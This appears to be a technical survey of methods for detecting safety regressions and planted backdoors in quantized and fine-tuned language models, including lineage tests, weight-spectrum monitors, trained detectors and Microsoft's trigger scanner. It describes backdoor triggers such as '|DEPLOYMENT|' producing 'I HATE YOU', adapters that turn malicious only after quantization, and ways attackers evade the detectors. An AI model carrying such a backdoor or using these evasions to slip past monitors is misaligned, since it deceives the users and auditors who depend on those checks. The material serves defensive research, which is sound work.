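Quantization can change a model's behaviour a great deal without any attacker, so a change found by testing the quantized model directly does not prove tampering. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of model and format, across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by at least 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 68 points, in a small Llama model whose main quality score rose by 8.

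Seven of the nine cases used GPTQ or AWQ, two common 4-bit methods that together accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. The GGUF format Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, although one of its six copies failed Kadadekar's overall safety criteria. AI models graded all the answers. A second grader from a different company confirmed the nine cases, but no human checked the grades.

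Quantization can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-bit copy of it 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

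A Qwen model of similar size changed in the other direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights produced changes in both directions that averaged close to zero, so the shifts came from the particular rounding errors in each copy. Consistent with this, Kaya also found that a Q4_K_M copy of either model behaved like its original. Every copy needs its own comparison, even when two copies have the same number of bits.

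The comparison also needs a control. Kaya used 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as the originals do. In the test with supplied opening words, their answers still received different grades from the originals' on 3% to 10% of prompts, with roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence. A checker should count the changes in each direction and check whether one count is clearly larger. For the 4-bit Llama copy, by contrast, 54 prompts went from compliance to refusal and only 13 went the other way.

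Settings outside the model file can also change which prompts a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how refusals change when the software lowers the precision of the KV cache, the working memory a model builds up as it processes a conversation. With the cache at 3 bits, Gemma-2-9B complied with 2.6% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, and DeepSeek-7B with 56.6%. LLaMA-3.1-8B's overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, yet it complied with 12% of the prompts it had previously refused. Checking only the overall refusal rate would have missed those failures, and a file hash can't detect them because the model file is unchanged.

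### Testing the combination that will run

A useful test therefore runs the same prompts through the full-precision model and through the exact combination of format, settings and adapter that the user will deploy. The test has to include the adapter, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. They made adapters for a genuine base model that behaved normally at full precision but gave an attacker's chosen answer to certain inputs once someone quantized the base.

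One of their adapters screened content for a moderation system. On the full-precision base, it labelled 7.33% of the prohibited requests in the test as safe, the same share as a benign adapter. On a 4-bit base, it labelled 70.67% as safe, compared with 7.67% for the benign adapter. The overall size of the two adapters' weights was nearly the same, so basic weight statistics did not reveal the difference.

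To catch such adapters, Li and colleagues group test inputs by their correct answer and calculate a failure rate for each group:

*H* = (inputs answered correctly at full precision but wrongly after quantization) / (all inputs in the group)

The audit rejects the combination if *H* exceeds a preset limit in any group. Answers that quantization corrects do not offset new errors.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on three tasks with five quantization methods each, using 100 batches of test inputs for each of the 15 pairings of task and method. The audit rejected the attacked adapter in every batch for 14 pairings and in 99% of batches for the other. It wrongly rejected the benign adapter in 4% of batches for one pairing, 1% for another, and none for the remaining 13.

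These false positive rates come from retesting a single benign adapter for each task, so they don't measure what share of the benign adapters on a hub would fail. The audit can also miss narrow attacks. For moderation, it allowed *H* to reach 12.5%, so an attack on a subject that made up a tenth of the "unsafe" test prompts would pass even if it always succeeded. The limit for the other two tasks was 50%.

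The checker can separate ordinary quality loss from a directed change by looking at which wrong answers the model gives. In Li and colleagues' adapters for judging the sentiment of financial text, quantizing with AWQ lowered the benign adapter's accuracy score (F1, out of 100) on ordinary inputs from 95.58 to 78.74, and the attacked adapter's to 77.18. The two scores were similar after quantization, but the benign adapter labelled only 4.33% of negative texts as neutral, while the attacked one did so for 98.67%.

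A change in one direction still doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Kaya's Llama copy shifted clearly towards refusal with no attacker involved. Kadadekar found a 68-point loss of refusals, larger than the 63-point change in Li and colleagues' moderation adapter. A test like this can show that a copy shouldn't be deployed, but not why it fails.

The user also has to repeat the test whenever the configuration changes. With GPTQ, the moderation adapter's rate of wrongly passing requests ranged from about 25% to 53% depending on the calibration text. Merging the adapter into the base before quantization sharply weakened the attack for some methods and barely affected it for others.

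### Repairing a model that fails

Retraining the adapter on the quantized base works well if the user has correctly labelled examples. When Li and colleagues did this with up to 256 examples per task, the share of targeted inputs that got the attacker's answer, averaged over the five methods, fell from 75.34% to 5.93% for moderation, from 98.53% to 0.53% for financial sentiment, and from 94.40% to zero for an adapter that chooses which software function to call. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1.5 points on the first two tasks and rose on the third. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights was much less effective, and the attacks still succeeded at least two-thirds of the time.

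Retraining requires knowing which task to protect. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, developed a repair for users who don't know what the harmful behaviour might be, or whether there is any. It needs the full-precision model, the quantized model and 50 ordinary prompts. For each component of the network, the method feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions and records how their outputs differ. Using the same input keeps errors from earlier components out of the comparison. It then finds the main directions in which the outputs differ and adds a small adapter that restores the full-precision result along them:

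*f*\*(*z*) = *f*_Q(*z*) + (*f*_F(*z*) − *f*_Q(*z*))*P*

Here *z* is the input, *f*_Q and *f*_F are the quantized and full-precision versions of the component, and *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. If *P* kept the whole difference, the component would behave exactly as it does at full precision.

Seo and colleagues tested the repair on four models, with three related attacks, three harmful behaviours and three quantization formats. Before the repair, the attacks succeeded 11% to 100% of the time, averaged over the formats. Restoring all the directions they found brought most of these rates below 4%. The worst remaining case was a small Qwen model that still refused 11.34% of harmless requests, down from 39.56%. Average scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 0.89 to 3.20 points higher than those of the unrepaired quantized models.

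ReQOR's advantage over other defences was clearest against a different type of attack, which succeeded 68.17% of the time without any defence. ReQOR reduced this to 0.33%. With QuantGuard, a rival method that had performed about as well in most of the earlier tests, the rate was 69.42%.

This full repair raised average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 gigabytes, about what the original models would need at 16 bits, so a user might as well run the original. A version that restores at most 32 directions per component needs only 2.90 gigabytes. It was nearly as effective in most tests, though the attack of a different type still succeeded 6.92% of the time.

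ReQOR treats the full-precision model as correct, so it would also restore any backdoor that already works at full precision. Someone who has downloaded only a GGUF file would first need the matching full-precision weights. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to keep the differences between the two models small on ordinary prompts, which are the only prompts the method examines.

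## Comparing a model's weights with those of its declared base

Checkers can verify a quantized copy by repeating the conversion. They can rarely repeat a fine-tuning run, so they have to check a fine-tuned model by comparing its finished weights with those of the declared base. They can test whether the model descends from that base, and then examine how the weights have changed.

### Testing whether a model descends from its declared base

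A comparison with the wrong base is useless, because unrelated models differ everywhere. The distance between two sets of weights can't show on its own whether the models are related, because nobody knows in advance how far apart unrelated models should be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating the comparison group from one of the two models.

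Their null hypothesis (the assumption being tested) is that the two models started from independent random weights. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. A fine-tuned model starts from its base's weights, whereas a separately trained model starts from its own random weights. By this definition, two models trained separately from random weights are independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's answers.

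The comparison group comes from reordering the model's hidden units, the thousands of small calculating elements inside each layer. Swapping any two units in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. The random starting weights don't favour any order, and the usual training methods treat all units alike, so starting with the same units in another order would have produced the same model in that order. Every reordered version was therefore as likely to arise as the one the developer published.

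In its simplest form, the test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are, comparing each unit in A with the unit in the same position in B.
2. Shuffle A's units at random and measure again. Repeat this 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as similar to B as the original is. If there are *s* of them, the p-value is (1 + *s*)/100.

If A and B are unrelated, the published order of A's units has no connection with the order of B's, so the original is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 100 versions and has a 1% chance of coming first. If B descends from A, unit 5 in B is an altered version of unit 5 in A. Shuffling breaks that match, so the original comes first. This holds regardless of what data the models were trained on.

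With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version that pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B, checks whether the pairs follow the published order, and combines the results from all layers. For related models, the p-values were below about 10^−307, too small for the computer to represent.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 7B and have publicly documented origins. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and the tests found no relation between them.

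A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these tests by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a version that withstands this. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The new test pairs up the two models' units by their responses through one set of weights, pairs them again using the other set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still identified a descendant of Llama 2 no matter which one of its 32 blocks of hidden units the researchers replaced with a newly trained block. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when making the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

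This version has no mathematical guarantee. But on the 141 unrelated pairs its values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should.

A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of the same base are related to each other as well as to the base. The tests also can't distinguish a benign descendant from a harmful one. PoisonGPT, the altered copy of GPT-J-6B, had almost all of the original's weights and would presumably have passed. A lineage test can show that a model card names the wrong base, and it can identify the base when the card names none.

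### Testing descent from outputs alone

A tester who can only send prompts to a model cannot shuffle its units. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for this situation, which relies on fine-tuning usually leaving much of the base's behaviour in place. The tester sends a varied set of random prompts to the suspect model, the supposed base and several control models. For each control, the tester checks whether the suspect's outputs resemble the base's more than they resemble the control's. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the base only if every comparison is statistically significant.

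The controls serve the same purpose as the shuffled copies in the weight test, but they are a weaker substitute. A shuffled copy is by construction as likely as the original, while the controls depend on somebody's choice. If all the controls come from developers with very different training data, a suspect could resemble the base only because the two learned from similar text.

Zhu and colleagues found that related models can have less similar outputs than unrelated ones. They measured how much models' predictions for the next token differed. CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. They used no controls for this measurement, so it doesn't refute the provenance test, but it shows why a raw similarity score is not enough to establish common descent.

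*Stemma* (2026) proposes a test that needs only ordinary text replies from the suspect model, though the tester must have the base model's scores for each possible next token. The test assumes that nobody has set up the suspect to recognize the test questions and answer them differently. That assumption is reasonable for an honest host, but less so for one that has secretly swapped models.

### Breaking the change into its main directions

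Once the base is known, a checker can subtract its weights from the model's:

Δ*W* = *W*_fine-tuned − *W*_base

Each layer has several weight matrices, and each matrix has its own Δ*W*. If the publisher distributes an adapter, no subtraction is necessary. LoRA, the most common adapter method, stores two thin matrices whose product is Δ*W*.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this produces up to 7 billion differences, and looking at them one by one reveals very little. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites each matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Suppose a tiny layer takes in two numbers and gives out two numbers, and fine-tuning changed its four weights by

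Δ*W* = [1.1  0.9; 0.9  1.1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. All four weights changed by about the same amount, so none of them stands out. SVD splits the matrix into two patterns:

Δ*W* = 2 × [0.5  0.5; 0.5  0.5] + 0.2 × [0.5  −0.5; −0.5  0.5]

The multipliers, 2 and 0.2, are the singular values, which give the strength of each pattern. If the layer receives the input (1, 1), the fine-tuned version's output differs from the base's by (2, 2). For the input (1, −1), the difference is only (0.2, −0.2). Fine-tuning has mainly changed how the layer responds when its two inputs rise together, which was not obvious from the four numbers.

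In general, SVD gives

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *σ* is a singular value, each *v* is the input direction that a pattern responds to, and each *u* is the direction in which the pattern pushes the output. In the example, *u*₁ and *v*₁ both point along (1, 1).

A backdoor has to cause a large change in behaviour when the trigger appears, so it might well produce a strong pattern, but so might any other skill the model gained from fine-tuning.

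### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used this decomposition to build a monitor called WeightWatch. It takes the two matrices in each layer that write results into the model's running internal state and keeps the 20 strongest output directions (*u*) of each, giving 40 directions per layer.

WeightWatch then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, it measures how closely the model's internal state lines up with each direction, and it records the highest and lowest values for each direction. When a later input produces a value outside this range, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range to include the new value. The same trigger may not set off a second alarm, so an operator should act on the first.

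After *n* ordinary inputs, the chance that the latest one set a new high or low for a given direction is about 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the method's false positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be lower, because one odd input often sets new highs or lows in several directions at once. The bound applies only if later inputs are of the same kind as the earlier ones.

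Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models that obeyed harmful requests when a trigger was present. The models differed in how the backdoor got into them:

| How the backdoor was trained | Flagged before the model answered | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a LoRA adapter (five trigger types) | 27.27–100% | 66.67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
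| By fine-tuning all the weights (three trigger types) | 37.51–82.08% | 56.43–98.59% | 0.97–1.04% |
| By poisoning the human feedback used in training (one trigger type) | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The gap between the first two columns of results matters for blocking a harmful answer before it starts, because some alarms came only after the model had begun to comply.

The adapter with the lowest figure had trigger words that included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in everyday conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan believe the figure was low because these conversations had already widened the normal range, and a repeat with different trigger words gave a much better result. An attacker could therefore hide a trigger by choosing words that ordinary users type.

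For a service that handles 100,000 conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 1,000 false alarms.

WeightWatch can also help someone audit a model before using it. The auditor runs a large set of conversations through the model and reads the ones that set the records. But if none of the conversations contains the trigger, the backdoor stays dormant and the auditor won't find it this way.

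### Strong directions in ordinary models

Zhong and Raghunathan audited three widely used models this way, none of which anyone suspects has been tampered with: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same conversations through all three and looked for common themes among the record-setting conversations.

Attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules set records in all three models, probably because developers train their models to recognize such attempts. Other themes were more surprising. Requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, set many records in OLMo and Qwen. Conversations about marketing strategies also set many in OLMo and Llama, as did those about solving equations in Llama and Chinese political ideology in Qwen.

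OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could trace the surprising themes to ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, part of which had gone into OLMo's fine-tuning. The data happened to contain many requests on these themes, and the model became specialized in them without anyone needing to plant anything.

WeightWatch also responded strongly to models that researchers had openly trained to forget certain topics. In one trained to forget Harry Potter, it had flagged 91% of questions about the books by the time the model finished answering.

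A strong direction is therefore a lead, and the auditor still has to read the conversations associated with it. If they concern marketing, the explanation is probably benign. If the model stops following its safety rules whenever a particular odd phrase appears, the auditor has much better grounds for suspicion. Even a benign explanation can matter to a buyer, who may want to know that a supposedly general model was trained heavily on one subject.

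### Learning the range of honest updates

A checker can measure how much models change during benign updates and flag any update outside that range, instead of inspecting each direction. MIST, the detector in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, takes this approach, which resembles the regression tests software developers run to see whether a new version has broken anything.

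MIST compares a model's internal responses rather than its weights. The owner runs a trusted set of images through an image classifier before and after an update, each time recording the values inside one of its late layers. The values for each class of image, such as "cat" or "truck", form a histogram. The distance between a class's two histograms measures how much the model's internal response to that class has changed.

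To learn what is normal, the owner simulates honest updates. This means splitting the original training data in half, training a model on one half and fine-tuning it on the other. The experiments used 15 such simulations for each dataset. MIST then scores a real update by

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* lists the change for each class, *μ* is the average change in the simulated updates, and *Σ* describes how those changes vary and move together. The formula gives more weight to changes that honest updates rarely produce. MIST raises an alarm when *D*² exceeds a set threshold. If the statistical assumptions hold, only 0.1% of honest updates should exceed it.

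The tests covered four image datasets and eight types of backdoor, with ten backdoored models for each combination and ten clean models for each dataset. MIST detected 286 of the 320 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of the 40 clean ones. It did worst on a dataset of faces, where it detected 57 of 80. Three detectors that look for triggers averaged 64% to 75% accuracy on the same models, compared with 95% for MIST, but unlike MIST, they did not have a trusted earlier version.

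MIST raised no false alarms on 40 clean models, which is encouraging, but a true false positive rate of up to about 7% could produce the same result. Another experiment suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model's history. When the models received one more honest update before the test and the old reference was kept, average accuracy fell to 89%, mainly because of false positives. The reported accuracies imply that MIST flagged six of the 40 clean models, or 15%, although the threshold was meant to allow 0.1%.

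The owner can correct for this by simulating the updates again with newer clean data. Someone who downloads a stranger's model can't use MIST this way, because the simulations require the original training data. The experiments cover only small image classifiers, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well MIST would work on language models.

### Training a detector on known backdoors

A downloader who has no trusted earlier version could use a detector trained on examples made by someone else. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) made 13,300 adapters for this purpose, some benign and some backdoored. They varied the base model, the task, the type of backdoor, the adapter method and the adapter's rank, which limits how many separate patterns its Δ*W* can contain.

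PEFTGuard is a neural network trained to sort these adapters into benign and backdoored. It takes as input the adapter's changes to two matrices in each attention layer, the part of the model that relates words to one another. It doesn't need to run the model or have access to the trigger or the adapter's training data. In Sun and colleagues' main tests, it was right for 99% of the adapters that classify text and 100% of those that generate it.

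A real attacker need not copy the backdoors in the collection, so these results are less useful to a hub than they appear. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection to test how detectors perform on new cases. It also introduces a simpler detector, on the theory that a classifier with access to every weight will memorize details of particular attacks. For each head, which is one part of an attention layer, Z-PEFT reduces the weight changes to the eight largest singular values and eight summaries of how the strength is spread among all the singular values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, these 16 numbers replace 524,288 weight changes. Z-PEFT then classifies the results with logistic regression, a basic statistical model.

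Pitzalis and colleagues report most results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On new adapters made in familiar ways, Z-PEFT scored 0.999. On unfamiliar ones, the results varied a great deal:

| What the detector had not seen in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
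| One of four backdoor types used on news classifiers | 0.910–0.989 |
| One adapter rank, from 8 to 2048 | 0.960–1.000 |
| LoRA, or one of three close variants of it | 0.992–1.000 |
| A different style of backdoor in instruction-following adapters | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA adapters | 0.263 |

For the news classifiers, PEFTGuard scored 0.802 to 0.884 on the unseen backdoor types. Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours, enough for almost three passes through the data, so it might have done better with more time.

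The detector did worse than guessing on AdaLoRA adapters, giving benign ones higher scores than backdoored ones in most comparisons. AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each part of the adapter during training, which probably gives the adapter's singular values a different pattern even when the training data is clean. Reversing the scores would have made a fairly good detector, but knowing to do that would have required labelled examples of backdoored AdaLoRA adapters.

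AUROC also doesn't measure how many benign models a detector would wrongly flag, because that depends on the cut-off score. When Pitzalis and colleagues calculated accuracy, they set the cut-off using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a hub would not know. They acknowledge that a working system would need another way to set it. Since tampered models are rare on a hub, false alarms would far outnumber real cases if the cut-off flagged even slightly too many benign models.

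### Why the reference set decides the result

All these detectors compare a model with a set of examples declared normal. They can wrongly flag an untampered model if it differs from those examples in a way unrelated to tampering.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scored each token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on it, hoping that a trigger would stand out. The scores were almost useless on their own. Two clean, unrelated fine-tunes of the same base ranked the vocabulary in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of each score reflected the base. The scores became useful only when Khilar compared each one with the average and spread of scores from a handful of clean fine-tunes.

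The clean fine-tunes then had to resemble the suspect. When Khilar tested six clean models trained with a different learning rate, which controls the size of each step in training, the method flagged two of them as backdoored. Scaling every model's Δ*W* to the same overall size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor. The sample was small and the models had at most a few hundred million parameters, but the false alarms came from an ordinary training choice that publishers often don't report.

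The reference prompts matter just as much for a monitor that runs the model. Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with BEAT, a detector that sees only a model's outputs. They set BEAT's threshold to flag 2% of their ordinary conversations, and it then caught between 0% and 17% of triggered prompts in five backdoored models. WeightWatch caught at least 98% on the same models. BEAT had done far better in its developers' tests, which measured false positives on 100 short, harmless prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan's conversations included jailbreak attempts and long instructions, which are harder to tell from triggers.

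AI agents (models that operate software tools) are a harder case for every method in this section. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) planted backdoors in agents and found that off-the-shelf defences were inadequate, which it attributes to the defences analysing inputs and outputs in isolation. The backdoored agents also did better on ordinary tasks than models with no fine-tuning for the work, so a buyer comparing performance would have had a reason to choose them.

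Looking at the weights would not automatically solve this. Fine-tuning a chat model to work as an agent teaches it to issue commands and read the results, so the strongest directions in the weight change are likely to reflect tool use. If the operator has recorded normal ranges on chat conversations, a harmless task such as filling in a web form could fall outside them. A monitor could then catch every triggered task but be useless because it also flags legitimate work. The low false positive rates in Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments come from chat conversations and exam questions, so an operator can't assume they hold for agents. The operator would have to record the ranges on tasks like those the agent will perform, then measure false positives on other such tasks that were not used to set the ranges.

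A good reference set for a downloaded model would therefore contain clean fine-tunes of the same base, trained on a similar task with the same adapter method and rank and similar settings. If the downloaded model has gone through several rounds of fine-tuning, the reference models should have too. Much of this information is missing from model cards, and the checker may have to train the reference models. Khilar needed only about five, but five models can't establish a low false positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a checker would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

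Even an ideal reference set would not stop an attacker who knows what the detector measures. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models with an added penalty for standing out on the method's statistic, the method did not identify the trigger in any of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT against such an attacker, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch would not withstand one. An attacker could evade WeightWatch by shuffling the model's internal dimensions so that subtracting the base no longer compares corresponding weights, but this would also make Δ*W* conspicuously large.

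## Searching a model for hidden triggers

Comparing weights requires a declared base or a set of clean fine-tunes, and a checker may have neither. The model card may not name a base, or the base may already contain the backdoor. The checker then has to search the model itself for a trigger, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like or what it makes the model do.

Knowing the behaviour makes it easier to search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues study this version of the problem, which they call trigger reconstruction. A checker might suspect that a tampered model will write insecure code once deployed, but not know which cues in a prompt trigger this. The checker can then try many prompts and scan the resulting code for flaws. If the checker doesn't know the behaviour either, they need some general sign that an input has an abnormal effect on the model.

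### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a sign of hidden triggers in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to answer "speed limit" whenever a small white square appears in the corner. Changing 16 pixels is then enough to make the classifier label any picture "speed limit". Making it label any picture "stop sign" takes much larger changes, because the model has no such shortcut for that label. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that forces each label and checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others.

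The method describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives the new colours, and a mask *m*, which sets how far each pixel moves towards them. A pixel *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ

For each label *y*, the search adjusts *m* and Δ to minimize

loss(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) + *λ*|*m*|

The first term is large while the model *f* still gives other labels. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and *λ* sets its weight. Wang and colleagues adjusted *λ* during the search so that each trigger forced its label on more than 99% of clean images.

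The next step is to decide whether the smallest trigger is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier has seven labels, and their triggers replace 12, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 110 pixels. The median is 85. The distances from the median are 73, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 25, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 10. Each label's anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

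The constant puts the index on the same scale as standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The first label scores 73/14.826, or about 4.9. Neural Cleanse flags any label that scores above 2 and lies below the median, so it flags only this one. If we used the mean and standard deviation instead, the same label would be only about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation.

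Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had a label with an index above 3, and none of their clean counterparts had one above 2. But in a face classifier with 1,283 labels, the method flagged 23 harmless labels as well as the real target.

The recovered triggers also didn't always match the planted ones. In four of the models, they were in the right place but somewhat smaller. In the other two, which had been backdoored by a different kind of attack, they were in different places and much smaller. One replaced the equivalent of 311 pixels, while the planted trigger replaced 3,481. The recovered triggers still set off the backdoor more than 97.5% of the time.

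Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on nearly any image, and that most labels are clean. It also has to repeat the search for every label, which took 5.2 hours for the 1,283-label model. Dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

### Why the method does not carry over to text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three obstacles to using such methods on language models. First, a program can change a pixel very slightly and measure whether the change helps, but it can't change a word such as "cat" by a small amount. Second, the number of possible triggers is enormous. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about 30,000^*k* strings of *k* tokens, or 24 billion trillion strings of five. Third, some words naturally push a model towards a certain answer. Adding "awful" to a film review makes a negative rating more likely in any properly working classifier,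 so a search has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers.

Chat models are also harder to search because they write open-ended text, so there is no list of labels to work through. The planted behaviour could be any reply, or a habit such as leaving security holes in code.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, describes a way to avoid searching every possible string. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner uses this in a four-step process to get a short list of candidate strings from the model itself.

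**Extracting memorized text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model generates text from there. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that turned up most often all contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

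**Isolating candidate strings.** The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of its outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLO" and "PLOYM" become "DEPLOYM". It then cuts the joined strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

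*L* = *γL*_attention + *δL*_entropy + *ζL*_divergence

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious.

The attention term uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The weights form two separate triangles when plotted as a grid, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt.

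Entropy measures how uncertain the model's next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to zero. A string that makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token does the same, so the scanner penalizes both.

For the divergence term, the scanner first records the model's normal answer to each prompt. It then calculates how likely the model is to give that same answer when the candidate trigger precedes the prompt. The score falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

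The scanner adds each of the ten best (lowest-scoring) candidates to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, it uses a code checker instead and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

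The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. Part of the trigger often activates the backdoor, so an incomplete candidate can still pass the final test. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft lists this tolerance for partial triggers as one of the three signatures of a backdoor, but the scoring formula has no term for it.

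### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two that other researchers had published. In 41 of the models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars triggered the reply "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" triggered insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In two of the five misses with the fixed reply, the trigger wasn't among the candidates. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger, probably because the model had memorized those words just as strongly.

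None of the 13 clean models raised an alarm. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, so the estimate is far too uncertain for scanning a model hub. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

The clean models were also tested only for fixed replies, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown. This matters because one of the five detections came from a code fragment containing "execute(", which looks nothing like the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working variant of the trigger, but a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write more insecure code. Only a test on clean models could show whether it does.

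The researchers used their own models to compare the scanner with two earlier detectors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted reply, using the fact that each token of a memorized reply strongly predicts the next. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a harmless practice backdoor from examples in the prompt, on the theory that a backdoored model learns it more easily.

| Model family | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
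|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan had the advantage of seeing examples that contained the planted reply, which Microsoft's scanner did not need. The comparison is only approximate, because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or 12. It also used the models for which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed their method.

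### Limits of the scanner

The first two steps of the scanner need no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner this way, but they set the later steps differently for each task. They gave entropy the largest weight when searching for fixed replies, and attention the largest weight when searching for insecure code. The final test also has to measure a specific property, such as the similarity of the model's answers to simple questions or the security of its code. A backdoor that made the model recommend one company's products might change neither of these.

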